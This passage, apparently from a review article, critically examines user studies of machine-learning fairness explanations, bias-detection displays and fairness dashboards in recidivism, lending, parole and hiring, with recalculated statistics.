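Subtracting 0.177 reverses a prediction of reoffending only if the predicted probability is between 50% and about 54%. This matches the published figures, in which the model's confidence in the 23 cases averaged 52% and never exceeded 54%.

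### Which style exposed which problem

Participants rated the raw-data model as less fair than the altered one (p = .03), and Dodge and colleagues don't single out any explanation style as best at exposing this difference. Participants also rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others (p < .001). This gap was wider with sensitivity and case explanations, the two single-case styles, than with the two styles that describe the whole model. The difference between sensitivity and influence explanations was statistically significant (p = .02), but the other comparisons favouring the single-case styles were borderline (p = .07).

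Sensitivity explanations had an obvious advantage because they stated the problem in words. One participant called such a prediction "racial profiling". But for the other 98% of defendants, sensitivity explanations would not mention race, even though the model used it in every prediction. An auditor who read them for six randomly chosen defendants would have only about a one-in-eight chance of seeing race mentioned, whereas an influence explanation would show the plus sign beside "African-American" every time.

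The results for case explanations are harder to interpret. The race-dependent predictions were also the least certain, so a case explanation would tend to show that only about half of the identical people had reoffended. One participant complained that a defendant was "compared to only 22 other identical individuals" and that barely half of them had reoffended. Someone could object to such weak evidence without noticing racial bias. In 16% of cases across the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome. This may be why participants tended to rate case explanations as less fair overall, although the difference was only borderline significant (p = .06 and .08).

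### How prior views changed the response

A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime, and they did not rate the raw-data model as less fair than the altered one. Sensitivity explanations lowered fairness ratings mainly among people who objected to the use of race. People who generally approved of using machine learning for decisions gave higher ratings when the explanation described the whole model.

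The statistical support for these patterns is fragile. In the first analysis, the researchers found no sign that sensitivity explanations were especially good at exposing the raw-data model's race-dependent predictions (p = .66 for the interaction). The result became significant (p = .03) only after they added participants' views and dropped terms that did not matter, which tends to make the remaining p-values too small. The third of participants who accepted the use of race were split across eight combinations of model and explanation, leaving only six or seven people in each. The researchers also asked about these "prior" views after participants had judged the six cases, so the cases may have influenced the views.

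In their written reasons, participants applied several criteria. Some trusted or distrusted statistics in general and rated every case similarly. Many objected to particular features, especially race and age. Others wanted information the model lacked, such as how long ago a conviction was. Almost everyone who questioned the data itself had seen demographic or case explanations. A few who saw the altered model complained that a prediction without race might not reflect reality, so some readers can see removing a bias as a fault.

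### Choosing between a fair model and a profitable one

People may also notice a bias and accept it. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) had 1,326 people choose between two investment models in 48 rounds. One model paid men and women the same return, while the other paid more on average but favoured one gender. For example, the first might pay everyone 50% and the second 40% to men and 80% to women. Participants were shown these returns, so they did not have to detect the bias themselves.

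Participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% of the time when they saw bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to subtract one return from another, while bars draw attention to the largest value. Self-interest had a larger effect than the format. When the unequal model favoured their own gender, men investing for themselves picked the fair one 17.3% of the time and women 26.1%. When it favoured the other gender, the figures were 49.6% and 68.5%.

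The advantage of text did not reappear in a follow-up with 410 people, where 41.0% chose the fair model with text and 42.7% with bars. The researchers say the two experiments are not comparable because the follow-up tested only two levels of bias. They also report the small reversal as highly significant, but that p-value is not meaningful. They calculated it from averages produced by resampling the participants' answers, so more resampling would have made it smaller without any new evidence. The test's 9,504 degrees of freedom correspond to 9,600 resampled averages across 96 combinations of conditions, not to 410 people.

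The third experiment added to the bar charts a warning that a model was unfair to a specific gender. Without a warning, participants chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. This rose to 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model and fell to 25.4% when the researchers deliberately put it on the fair one. The p-values have the same flaw, but the differences are large. Many people apparently followed the warning even when the bars beside it contradicted it, so a fairness tool that flags the wrong model could do harm.

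### Six displays of the same loan decisions

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, by several members of the same team, covers explanations of single decisions rather than choices between models. It reports eleven surveys of 818 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Everyone saw the same seven loan cases: three men, three women, and one pair, a man and a woman who were identical in every feature except sex but received different decisions. Six of the surveys compared existing displays.

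SHAP's waterfall plot shows each feature's contribution to the decision as a step between the base value and the prediction, while its force plot puts the contributions end to end in a single bar. LIME shows similar contributions as bars, and ELI5, a software package, lists them in a coloured table. Ceteris-paribus profiles use graphs instead, and Anchors uses rules.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
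|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The four displays that state each feature's effect explicitly had an average comprehension score of 38.97, compared with 23.46 for the two that leave readers to infer it. The gap partly reflects the questions. LIME users earned 27.8 of their 41.2 points by identifying which features pushed the model towards yes or no, which LIME shows directly. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles were never meant to show feature importance. So a low score doesn't mean that people misunderstood what the profiles do show. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding (r = 0.33).

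A larger comparison of SHAP's charts, with no fairness task, supports the finding that simple displays are enough. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 lay people on predictions of house prices. Bar charts and waterfall plots did equally well. Force plots did worse at first, lowering an average participant's chance of answering a basic question correctly from about 87% to 77% in the original experiment. The gap disappeared once people had used another chart. Reading times differed little, although people took longer over basic questions with force plots. More natural layouts brought no notable improvement. People who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly, much like the data scientists who confidently misread SHAP's axes.

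### Why people who understood more trusted less

In the loan surveys, people with higher comprehension scores tended to trust the model less (r = −0.28). The correlation is modest, and corresponds to about 8% of the variation in trust. Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis to see whether perceived bias could account for it. This splits the link into two steps. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

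indirect effect = 0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

A person who scored ten points higher on comprehension would therefore be expected to trust the model about six points less by this route. The remaining direct link between comprehension and trust was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. People who understood the model may have seen its bias and lost trust in it. But the same survey measured trust and perceived fairness, so people who already distrusted loan software may instead have been more willing to call it unfair.

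The researchers therefore ran three experiments that each changed one thing. In the first, they added explicit values to ceteris-paribus profiles. In the second, they replaced the biased model with one trained to recommend loans at similar rates to men and women, and to younger and older people. The biased model had recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. In the third, they kept the biased model and compared a simplified display with a more complicated one that had extra graphs appearing under the mouse pointer.

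The table gives standardized differences, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The last two columns are p-values recalculated assuming that each survey had about 75 independent participants.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust | p for bias | p for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values added | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 | .18 | .11 |
| Biased model replaced by fair one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 | .04 | .01 |
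| Display made more complicated | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 | .10 | .22 |

The paper reports p < .001 for every effect on perceived bias and trust. Differences this small can't produce such p-values with 150 people, but most of them could if the analysis counted each person's answers to the seven cases as separate observations. One person's answers tend to be similar, so seven answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of seven people. The recalculation may be too strict, because averaging a person's answers removes some noise and can make the standardized differences larger. The correct p-values probably lie between the reported and recalculated ones.

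The effect of explicit values on comprehension is well supported either way, and there is reasonable evidence that people trusted the fair model more. The claim that a more complicated display hides bias and raises trust needs to be replicated, because neither effect is significant in the recalculation.

### Whether perceived bias measures detection

The model was biased in ten of the eleven surveys, so higher perceived bias can look like better detection. A participant who would call any loan model biased would get a high score in all ten. Detecting bias requires telling biased models from fair ones, which only the experiment with the fair model tested. Its difference of 0.33 means that a random person who saw the biased model gave a higher bias score than a random person who saw the fair one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This result is weak even though the display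 in that experiment combined the features that had helped comprehension most.

The questions may partly explain this. The measure of perceived bias combined four answers: whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, whether it used all the features it should, whether it used unnecessary ones, and whether it was fair. Two of these concern the choice of features, so someone who only thinks a lender should look at credit history will appear to perceive bias. The question about discriminating factors has a similar problem, because a model can include sex as an input and still treat men and women alike. Kaufman and colleagues note that some people called even the fair model discriminatory merely because it included sex or age. All 19 non-binary participants across the surveys considered the model discriminatory, whichever one they saw.

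The two SHAP charts show identical information, yet the average bias score was 15.0 with the force plot and 12.6 with the waterfall. If the gap is not chance, something other than the evidence of bias affected people's answers. Their expectations about their own loans may also have mattered. People who thought the model would approve them, or would be right to refuse them, perceived much less bias (a standardized difference of −0.98). This difference is a correlation, but it is three times as large as the effect of making the model fair.

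Written answers give a better idea of what people notice. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 crowd workers eight decisions by a model meant to predict who would pass the US bar exam. The model predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the decision and a note about who built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third also saw charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

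Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group correctly explained how the model worked. People who saw everything agreed with the model's decisions 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. The groups were small, and their ratings of gender bias and overall bias did not differ significantly. This study also had no fair model for comparison.

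The two studies added different kinds of information, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether more information helps. The loan displays with explicit values showed the effect of sex as a number. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature weights and added details about grades and test scores, which encouraged people to invent innocent reasons for each decision. The model's 93.7% accuracy also sounded impressive, although predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

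### Fairness explanations shown during parole decisions

An explanation could also change the reader's own decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people in the US to grant or deny parole. The participants were Black men, Black women, white men and white women in equal numbers. They made some decisions alone, some with advice from an AI, and some with advice and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it harmed and how much each feature contributed. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions.

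The researchers built the cases from COMPAS records and copied each criminal history across race and sex, so every group had the same histories and the same rate of reoffending. For each participant, they calculated the gap in accuracy between male and female candidates, and between Black and white ones, ignoring which group was judged more accurately. In the published averages, bias appears to fall by more than half.

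| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from an unbiased person (calculated) | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Usability score (of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The number of decisions can explain this fall. Someone who judges eight candidates sees only four of each sex, and getting three men and two women right already produces a gap of 25 points. Luck evens out over more decisions. For a person who is right 60% of the time regardless of the candidate's group, the average gap is roughly:

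expected gap ≈ 1.13 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / decisions per group)

An exact calculation shows that unbiased participants would be expected to produce gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points with 4, 8 and 16 decisions per group. The published gaps are no larger than these in any condition. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not matter, but unbiased participants would produce the same results without the chart, so the data provide no good evidence that the chart reduced bias.

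The paper also reports that the chart helped people deny parole to the right candidates. On average, 45% of a participant's denials were correct when working alone and 63% with the chart. The 45% is odd, because half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right in 60% of their decisions, which means that at least 56% of all their denials combined must have been correct. The average may be low because some participants denied parole to nobody and their undefined percentages were counted as zero. This would happen more often with eight decisions than with 32.

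Even a genuine improvement would have limited meaning, because there was no biased model behind the charts. To control what participants saw, the researchers generated the bias figures randomly and arranged for the advice to be right half the time. A chart showing high bias therefore contained no information about whether the advice for that candidate was wrong. Participants read the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, but these figures measure how well they read charts, not whether they could detect discrimination.

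If the chart affected decisions, it would have to be by reminding people of bias or making them think harder about each case. Daish and colleagues argue that varying the order of the conditions rules out a simple reminder effect. Varying the order spreads carry-over effects evenly between conditions, but the chart still reminded people of racial bias whenever it appeared. A plain sentence such as "this AI may be biased" might work as well as the chart and be easier to use. Testing that would require a group that sees only the sentence, the same number of decisions in every condition, and a real model whose bias the chart describes correctly.

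## Data scientists, loan officers and affected people setting fairness criteria for credit

In most of the experiments so far, researchers or toolkits set the definition of bias before participants looked for it. Four studies of credit decisions let people choose which attributes to check, which metric to apply and how large a gap to accept. Data scientists at an Italian bank favoured comparisons between groups, while its loan officers asked whether each applicant could afford the loan. People without AI training wanted to check many more attributes than experts usually do, and set strict limits. But their choices also depended on what the researchers offered them, and some misunderstood the metrics they chose.

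### Loan officers and data scientists at one bank

For *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues held separate workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists, who discussed fairness and examined 1,000 real loan applications. The team then built a prototype, FairHIL, based on the participants' requests. Another eight loan officers and nine data scientists each tried it for an hour while thinking aloud.

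In the workshops, the data scientists mostly discussed group fairness and expected to have a choice of metrics. One doubted that individual fairness could be measured objectively, asking, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" The loan officers also worried about groups, such as young people and foreigners, but focused on individuals. One asked why an applicant who could afford a loan should get a different answer depending on whether it was for a car or for healthcare.

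The loan officers drew different conclusions despite their knowledge of lending. One thought it significant that the bank rejected non-citizens about ten percentage points more often than citizens. Another saw "nothing unusual" in the higher approval rate for citizens, reasoning that they usually earn more.

The two groups still wanted much the same information. Of the 37 requirements that Nakao and colleagues list, 25 came from both groups, ten only from data scientists and two only from loan officers. The requests that only data scientists made included automatic optimisation of the model and details of where the data came from. The loan officers wanted to test how changing an applicant's details would affect the result, and to tell data scientists which attributes not to use.

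| FairHIL component | Data scientists in favour (of 9) | Loan officers in favour (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Combining features to examine subgroups | 9 | 7 |
| Comparing similar applications | 9 | 6 |
| Importance of each feature in the model | 9 | 6 |
| Feature weights for one application | 7 | 5 |
| Building a custom metric | 7 | 4 |
| The model's confidence in a prediction | 4 | 3 |

These counts show how many people said they would use a component or found it useful, not how often they used it. With 17 people, the differences between the groups are too small to be reliable. The data scientists' interest in individual applications surprised the researchers, because the data scientists had paid little attention to individual fairness in the workshops.

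FairHIL offered data scientists five fairness metrics but loan officers only one, the gap in selection rates, so the test can't show which standard metric loan officers would have chosen. The loan officers who liked the custom builder wanted to define affordability and approve anyone who met the definition, regardless of other attributes. Someone would still have to decide whether the definition was fair. For example, requiring several years in the same job would exclude many young people.

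Five of the eight loan officers had trouble with the term "target", meaning the outcome a model predicts, and four had trouble with "sensitive features". They often thought both terms meant any feature that mattered to the decision. A loan officer who marked income as sensitive for this reason would make the tool check for a bias they did not mean to test.

### Matching attributes to metrics

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave similar choices to people without AI training who might one day apply for credit. They recruited 30 people in Glasgow, most of them in their twenties, and analysed the answers of 26. Participants examined a model that used 20 features from an old German dataset to rate applicants as good or bad credit risks.

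Each session lasted about 110 minutes. Participants selected and ranked the features they considered crucial for fairness, then matched features to one of eight standard metrics or described their own. For each match, they set a tolerance (the most unfairness they would accept) from 0% to 100%. Finally, they could change their ranking.

Participants selected six features on average. The most common were gender and foreign-worker status, with 21 participants each, and age, with 20. Experts usually check these three in this dataset. But 15 participants also selected whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 selected the number of dependents, and 10 selected the purpose of the loan. The loan amount was the only feature nobody selected.

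Sixteen participants said a feature they had selected was irrelevant to repaying a loan, and 12 objected to discrimination based on inherent traits or social labels. Eight did not want the model to prejudge people's choices, such as the purpose of a loan.

| Metric | Times chosen (of 128) |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| Custom metric | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
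| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Equal false positive rates or predictive parity | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Conditional statistical parity compares selection rates among people who are alike in some other respect, such as women and men with similar jobs. Participants who chose it for dependents wanted to take savings or salary into account. Those who chose counterfactual fairness often wanted to remove the influence of irrelevant features. Five people chose equalized odds for foreign workers because it covers both qualified and unqualified applicants.

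Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. The few who applied one metric to many features count more heavily in the totals. One person accounts for eight of the 18 choices of consistency, another for eight of the 20 choices of equal opportunity, and a third for eight of the 28 custom metrics.

Most custom metrics combined standard ones. Two participants created five of these by combining equal opportunity with the true negative rate, the share of unqualified people whom the model refuses. If they wanted both the true positive and true negative rates to be equal across groups, their metrics were equivalent to equalized odds, which was already an option.

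### How strict the tolerances were

The average tolerance was 6% for counterfactual fairness by age, 3.5% for conditional statistical parity by number of dependents, and 3.2% for equalized odds by foreign-worker status. Individual answers varied much more. One participant allowed 0.5% for every feature, another allowed 20% for almost all of them, and a third participant allowed up to 40%.

Luo and colleagues consider these limits strict compared with the gap of 10 percentage points that developers often accept and the 20% shortfall allowed by the four-fifths rule. The second comparison depends on the approval rate, because the rule uses a ratio. If a model approves 85% of the most favoured group, the rule allows a gap of 17 points. If it approves 20%, the rule allows 4 points, so a 5-point tolerance would be more lenient than the rule.

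The wording of the question may also have encouraged participants to set low limits. Researchers asked for "the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept" without showing how a stricter limit might affect accuracy or the number of loans. Some participants first demanded perfect fairness, then relaxed their limits after considering what was practical.

Limits this low are also hard to check with the 200 applicants in the test data, of whom 145 were men and 55 were women. The model rated 85% of them as good risks. If men and women had the same 85% chance of a good rating, the gap between their rates would still vary by chance, with a standard error of:

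√(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/55 + 1/145)) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

A model that treated both sexes alike would therefore show a gap above 3 points about 60% of the time, and above 5 points more than a third of the time.

Metrics that split people into smaller groups are even less stable. Among applicants with more than four years in their job, the model gave good ratings to 14 of 15 women and 74 of 81 men, a gap of 2 points. If one more of these women had received a bad rating, the gap would have been 4.7 points, exceeding a 3.5% limit.

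The same percentage also means different things for different metrics. With 200 applicants, a 5% tolerance for counterfactual fairness allows ten decisions to depend on the feature, while a 5% tolerance for demographic parity by gender allows a gap equivalent to about three of the 55 women.

### When several people must agree

A lender can't use a separate definition of fairness for each applicant. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) studied how 18 people without AI training negotiated a shared definition. Each person first explored eight metrics alone, ranked their three favourites, set limits and gave reasons. They then met in teams, reviewed the definitions, and had to choose or create a metric that reconciled everyone's preferences.

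The researchers conclude that this process helps people express and negotiate their preferences, and identify strategies people used to reach a consensus. In *I think this is fair*, the same team warns that negotiations can end in deadlock and are hard to run with many people. A consensus can also preserve a prejudice that all the participants share.

Voting would be quicker than negotiating, but a vote may not produce a clear winner. Suppose three people rank three metrics like this:

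| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Equal opportunity | Counterfactual fairness | Consistency |
| Ben | Counterfactual fairness | Consistency | Equal opportunity |
| Carla | Consistency | Equal opportunity | Counterfactual fairness |

Two of the three prefer equal opportunity to counterfactual fairness, two prefer counterfactual fairness to consistency, and two prefer consistency to equal opportunity. Whichever metric the team adopts, a majority would prefer another, a situation known as the Condorcet paradox.

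A lender could also adopt the most popular combinations of feature and metric. But among the six features that participants selected most, the most popular combination with a standard metric was counterfactual fairness for telephones, which only six of the 26 people chose. If the lender instead tried to satisfy everyone by requiring that changing any feature on anybody's list never alter a decision, the model could use only the loan amount.

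### Criteria written by affected people

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people to write their own criteria for the same kind of credit model. Participants first said what fairness meant to them. Researchers then explained eight standard metrics as examples and helped participants turn their ideas into criteria. A prototype checked the model against these criteria during the session, and researchers wrote code for any criteria the prototype did not support.

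| Type of criterion | Criteria (of 47) | Participants (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several standard metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |

Of the 47 criteria, 28 (60%) matched an established idea. About a third of the 47 used a standard metric unchanged. Another three, from the six "new" measures, were the false negative rate, which is common in machine learning but was not among the examples. Another ten, from the 18 rules about features, barred the model from using certain features, an approach known as fairness through unawareness.

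Other rules were more detailed. One participant wanted the model to use credit history and savings, give no weight to gender or age, and give credit history the most weight. The prototype scored such criteria by the percentage of rules the model followed. A model that followed three of five rules would score 60% and fail under a 20% tolerance. Breaking a rule about gender lowers the score as much as breaking one about the order of two financial features.

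Some live checks also relied on artificial data. When the dataset had nobody in a group that a participant wanted to protect, the researchers generated applicants who resembled the real ones. The prototype could then produce a result, but that result provides little evidence about how the model would treat real people from that group.

The average workload score was 7.00 out of 21, partly because physical demand, which is hardly relevant to the task, scored only 2.7. Mental demand averaged 11.9 and effort 10.6. Participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on ten multiple-choice questions about fairness concepts. They took this test after about an hour and a half of explanation and help, so their scores don't show how well they could have written criteria without help.

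### Turning a sentence into a test

One participant wanted to protect unskilled workers. In plain language, the criterion was that unskilled workers with good credit should be as likely to get a good rating as other people with good credit. This is equal opportunity applied to jobs:

P(rated good | good credit, unskilled) = P(rated good | good credit, other job)

A tool also needs a limit, such as a gap of no more than 5 percentage points. The table shows invented results for 200 applicants.

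| Rated good by the model | Unskilled | Other jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with good credit | 22 of 28 (78.6%) | 98 of 112 (87.5%) | 8.9 points |
| People with bad credit | 6 of 12 (50.0%) | 16 of 48 (33.3%) | 16.7 points |
| Everyone | 28 of 40 (70.0%) | 114 of 160 (71.3%) | 1.3 points |

The model fails because the gap among people with good credit is 8.9 points. It would pass if the limit were 10 points, or if it gave good ratings to two more of the 28 unskilled workers with good credit.

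The participant's wording matters as much as the limit. If the participant had said only that unskilled workers should have "the same chance", a researcher might have chosen demographic parity, and the model would have passed with a gap of 1.3 points. This gap is small because the model approves unskilled workers with bad credit more often than other applicants with bad credit, which offsets its lower approval rate for unskilled workers with good credit. A researcher who helps turn the participant's words into a metric should therefore show them a case in which the possible metrics give different results.

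Details can also change when researchers turn a participant's criterion into a formula. Luo and colleagues describe another participant's criterion as covering loans of up to one year, but their formula for it covers loans of up to 24 months.

### Should affected people set the criteria?

The main argument for involving affected people is that deciding whom to protect, and from what, is a value judgment, and knowing statistics does not give data scientists special authority to make it. Borrowers may also notice problems that a standard list of attributes omits. For example, an expert who checked only age, gender and foreign-worker status might not have asked why a telephone should affect someone's credit rating.

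Critics can reply that stated preferences depend on how researchers present the choice. In *I think this is fair*, ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities during the session. This alone is weak evidence that preferences are unstable, because most of the ten moved only one feature and may have learned something.

The two studies of affected people differ in more worrying ways. Nobody in the first study chose demographic parity, but at least two people in the second included it in their criteria. The first study was designed to assess outcomes, so the researchers excluded all data from four people who cared only about which features the model used, and some data from three others. The second study allowed rules about features, and 12 of 18 people wrote them. The participants and materials also differed, so framing may not explain the whole change. Several people in the second study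 also went beyond the options they were given, asking to ban features or count false negatives, although the prototype supported neither.

Luo and colleagues judged from participants' comments during the task that they understood the metrics, but did not test this. One participant wrongly thought that achieving either counterfactual fairness or consistency would also achieve the other. A model can ignore gender completely and still give different ratings to two very similar women. The people who wanted to ban features may not have realised that other features can stand in for the banned ones. The FairAware study tested lay people's understanding more directly by quizzing hiring staff and job seekers.

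These objections also apply to practitioners, since most of those Deng and colleagues observed copied their fairness checks from example code. Framing or misunderstanding could still affect the decision if it were left to experts.

It would be reasonable for affected people to decide which groups and harms matter most, and for specialists to propose tests and explain where those tests disagree. Affected people could then see how each limit would affect approvals and errors before confirming their choice. Participants in these studies never saw such trade-offs, and none were asked again weeks later to check whether their answers had changed.

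Better explanations would not remove every disagreement. One participant thought that someone borrowing for a business should have priority over someone buying a television. Another, in the earlier study, objected to judging whether one purpose was better than another. Both understood the feature, so a lender or regulator would still have to choose between their views.

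## Hiring staff and job seekers using a fairness dashboard

In the credit studies, researchers explained the metrics and were available to help, so the results don't show what people would have understood alone. Verheyden and colleagues had 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers use the FairAware dashboard online, without a researcher beside them, and tested them before and after. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they had chosen, but the median score on the final test was 43%. Those who named the right group had spent longer on the tasks, but the researchers found no link between naming it and understanding the dashboard.

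### What the dashboard shows

FairAware checks a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The program compares each candidate's skills with those the vacancy requires:

match score = required skills that the candidate has / all required skills

Verheyden and colleagues planted a bias in their artificial records by giving women two fewer skills on average. They did the same to candidates aged 54 and over. Candidates and vacancies draw on the same list of 18 skills, so having two fewer skills lowers the average match score by about 2/18, or 0.11.

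The formula ignores gender, so the program treats a woman and a man with the same skills alike. Some people would therefore blame the records rather than the program. A flip test that changes only gender would show no difference, and the paper doesn't explain whether FairAware's test changes the candidate's skills too.

Statistical parity appears in the dashboard as "group balance", disparate impact as "impact ratio" and the flip test as "what-if fairness", while consistency keeps its name. The overall score is a weighted combination of these four metrics. With equal weights, a 28-point drop in one rescaled metric lowers the overall score by 7 points.

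The home page shows the three groups with the most bias and lets users look up others. On separate pages, users can read explanations of the metrics, adjust the weights, or follow possible causes of a bias through a causal graph, as in Silva.

The team designed FairAware with HR specialists and changed it after early trials. The overall number originally measured bias, so lower was better. One tester found this confusing, so the team reversed it. Two of five testers overlooked the colours that marked good and bad values, and two others wanted them to be more visible, so the team added traffic-light backgrounds. Two testers didn't understand the 80% rule for the impact ratio, and the proposed solution was to drop it from the help text because the colours already showed when a value was too low. These changes make bad results easier to spot but don't explain what the metric means.

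### Three tasks and a test of understanding

Sessions lasted about 71 minutes. Participants followed a tutorial, took the test, spent about 17 minutes on three tasks, and took the same test again. In the first task, they chose the attribute they considered most important and named the group that suffered the most bias. In the second, they set the metric weights to reflect their own idea of fairness. In the third, they looked for another attribute that might have influenced the bias they found.

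No validated test of this kind existed, so the team wrote one with nine questions worth 12.5 points.

| Type of question | Share of points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 16% | What does an impact ratio of 0.75 mean? |
| Simulation | 36% | What happens to the overall score if group balance worsens from 1.3% to −20%? |
| Articulation | 48% | What does an overall score of 78% mean, and how does the dashboard calculate it? |

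The researchers marked open answers against a list of points. For the last example, participants earned half a mark each for explaining that the score indicates overall fairness, that a higher score is better, that it combines the four metrics, and that the metrics are weighted. They lost half a mark for a false statement. Two researchers independently marked a tenth of the answers, and their agreement was substantial (weighted kappa = 0.728).

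The test mostly covers how FairAware works. Nine of the 12.5 points concern the overall score, 1.5 concern the causal graph, and two are for defining metrics. Someone could therefore understand disparate impact well and still get a low mark because they did not understand this dashboard's weighting.

### What participants found and what they understood

| Answer to the first task | Participants (of 70) |
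|---|---|
| The right group | 42 |
| Unclear, typically "gender" instead of "women" | 14 |
| Too vague in some other way | 8 |
| The wrong group | 4 |
| A metric, or "I don't know" | 2 |

Only four people clearly named the wrong group. If the 14 who gave unclear answers had all identified the right group, the success rate would be 80% instead of 60%.

The task measured how well people read the dashboard more than whether they could detect discrimination. Changing the weights could change which group had the lowest score, so the researchers had to account for each participant's weights when marking answers. The question also assumed that some group suffered bias, so the researchers could not tell whether people would wrongly judge a fair program to be biased.

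The median score on the test of understanding rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterwards, a gain of less than half a point out of 12.5. The gain was statistically significant (p = .041), but practice might explain it, because everyone took the same test twice and no comparison group did this without using the dashboard. The tutorial came before the first test, so the gain doesn't include anything people learned from it.

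How well people appeared to understand the impact ratio depended on the question format. Before the tasks, 40 people (57%) chose its correct meaning from a list. The next question asked them to explain the metric in their own words, and 16 of those 40 got no marks, even though the list was still visible.

Guessing may account for some of the difference. If everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed among the four options, a result of 57% would mean that only about 43% knew it, which is close to the 41% who earned full marks for their explanation. But 11 of the 29 people with full marks had not chosen the right option. The marking may partly explain this, because someone could earn full marks by writing that the metric compares a group with the most privileged one, without knowing how to read a value of 0.75.

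### Feeling familiar with the metrics

After the tasks, participants rated statements such as "It is easy to follow what the system does". These ratings of perceived understanding were more strongly linked to familiarity than to test scores.

| Correlation with | Perceived understanding | Measured understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with fairness metrics | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
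| Familiarity with statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mental workload | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Measured understanding | 0.26 | – |

People's ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of 0.26 with the understanding shown in their answers, similar to the 0.33 that Kaufman and colleagues found for explanation charts. Two HR employees who had scored well on a screening quiz about their field gave superficial answers but felt they understood the dashboard. One of them explained a choice with "because it is very clear". Others gave good answers but rated their understanding modestly.

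Verheyden and colleagues conclude that familiarity improves perceived but not measured understanding. The claim about measured understanding is too strong, because with 70 people a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderate one of about 0.4. Even the difference between 0.51 and 0.26 is uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.07 on a standard test. Still, the results give organisations good reason not to rely on people's own judgment of how well they understand a fairness tool.

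In the usage logs, clicks, hovers and page visits did not correlate with test scores, perceived understanding or workload. The 22 participants who named the home page among the most helpful parts of the dashboard averaged 58% on the final test, compared with 39% for everyone else. The 28 who named the page of explanations did no better than the rest. The home page probably didn't cause the higher test scores, because people had to understand the dashboard's overall score to find that page helpful.

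### Why longer sessions may have gone with better answers

Verheyden and colleagues call time on task the only significant predictor of naming the right group (p = .011). They don't report how much longer successful participants took, so the effect could be large or small. Successful participants were also younger (p = .020). Based on the published test statistic, a randomly chosen successful participant would be younger than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about two-thirds of the time.

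Neither result is strong after allowing for the number of comparisons. The paper relates success to at least eight variables: time, both test scores, perceived understanding, workload, age, gender, and whether the participant was an HR employee or a job seeker. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.006 for significance.

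The researchers did not control how long people took, and people who care about the task will probably take longer and write clearer answers. Of the 28 unsuccessful participants, 22 gave unclear or vague answers, which a person in a hurry might do even after correctly spotting the worst group. Time spent may therefore be a better predictor of careful answering than of noticing bias.

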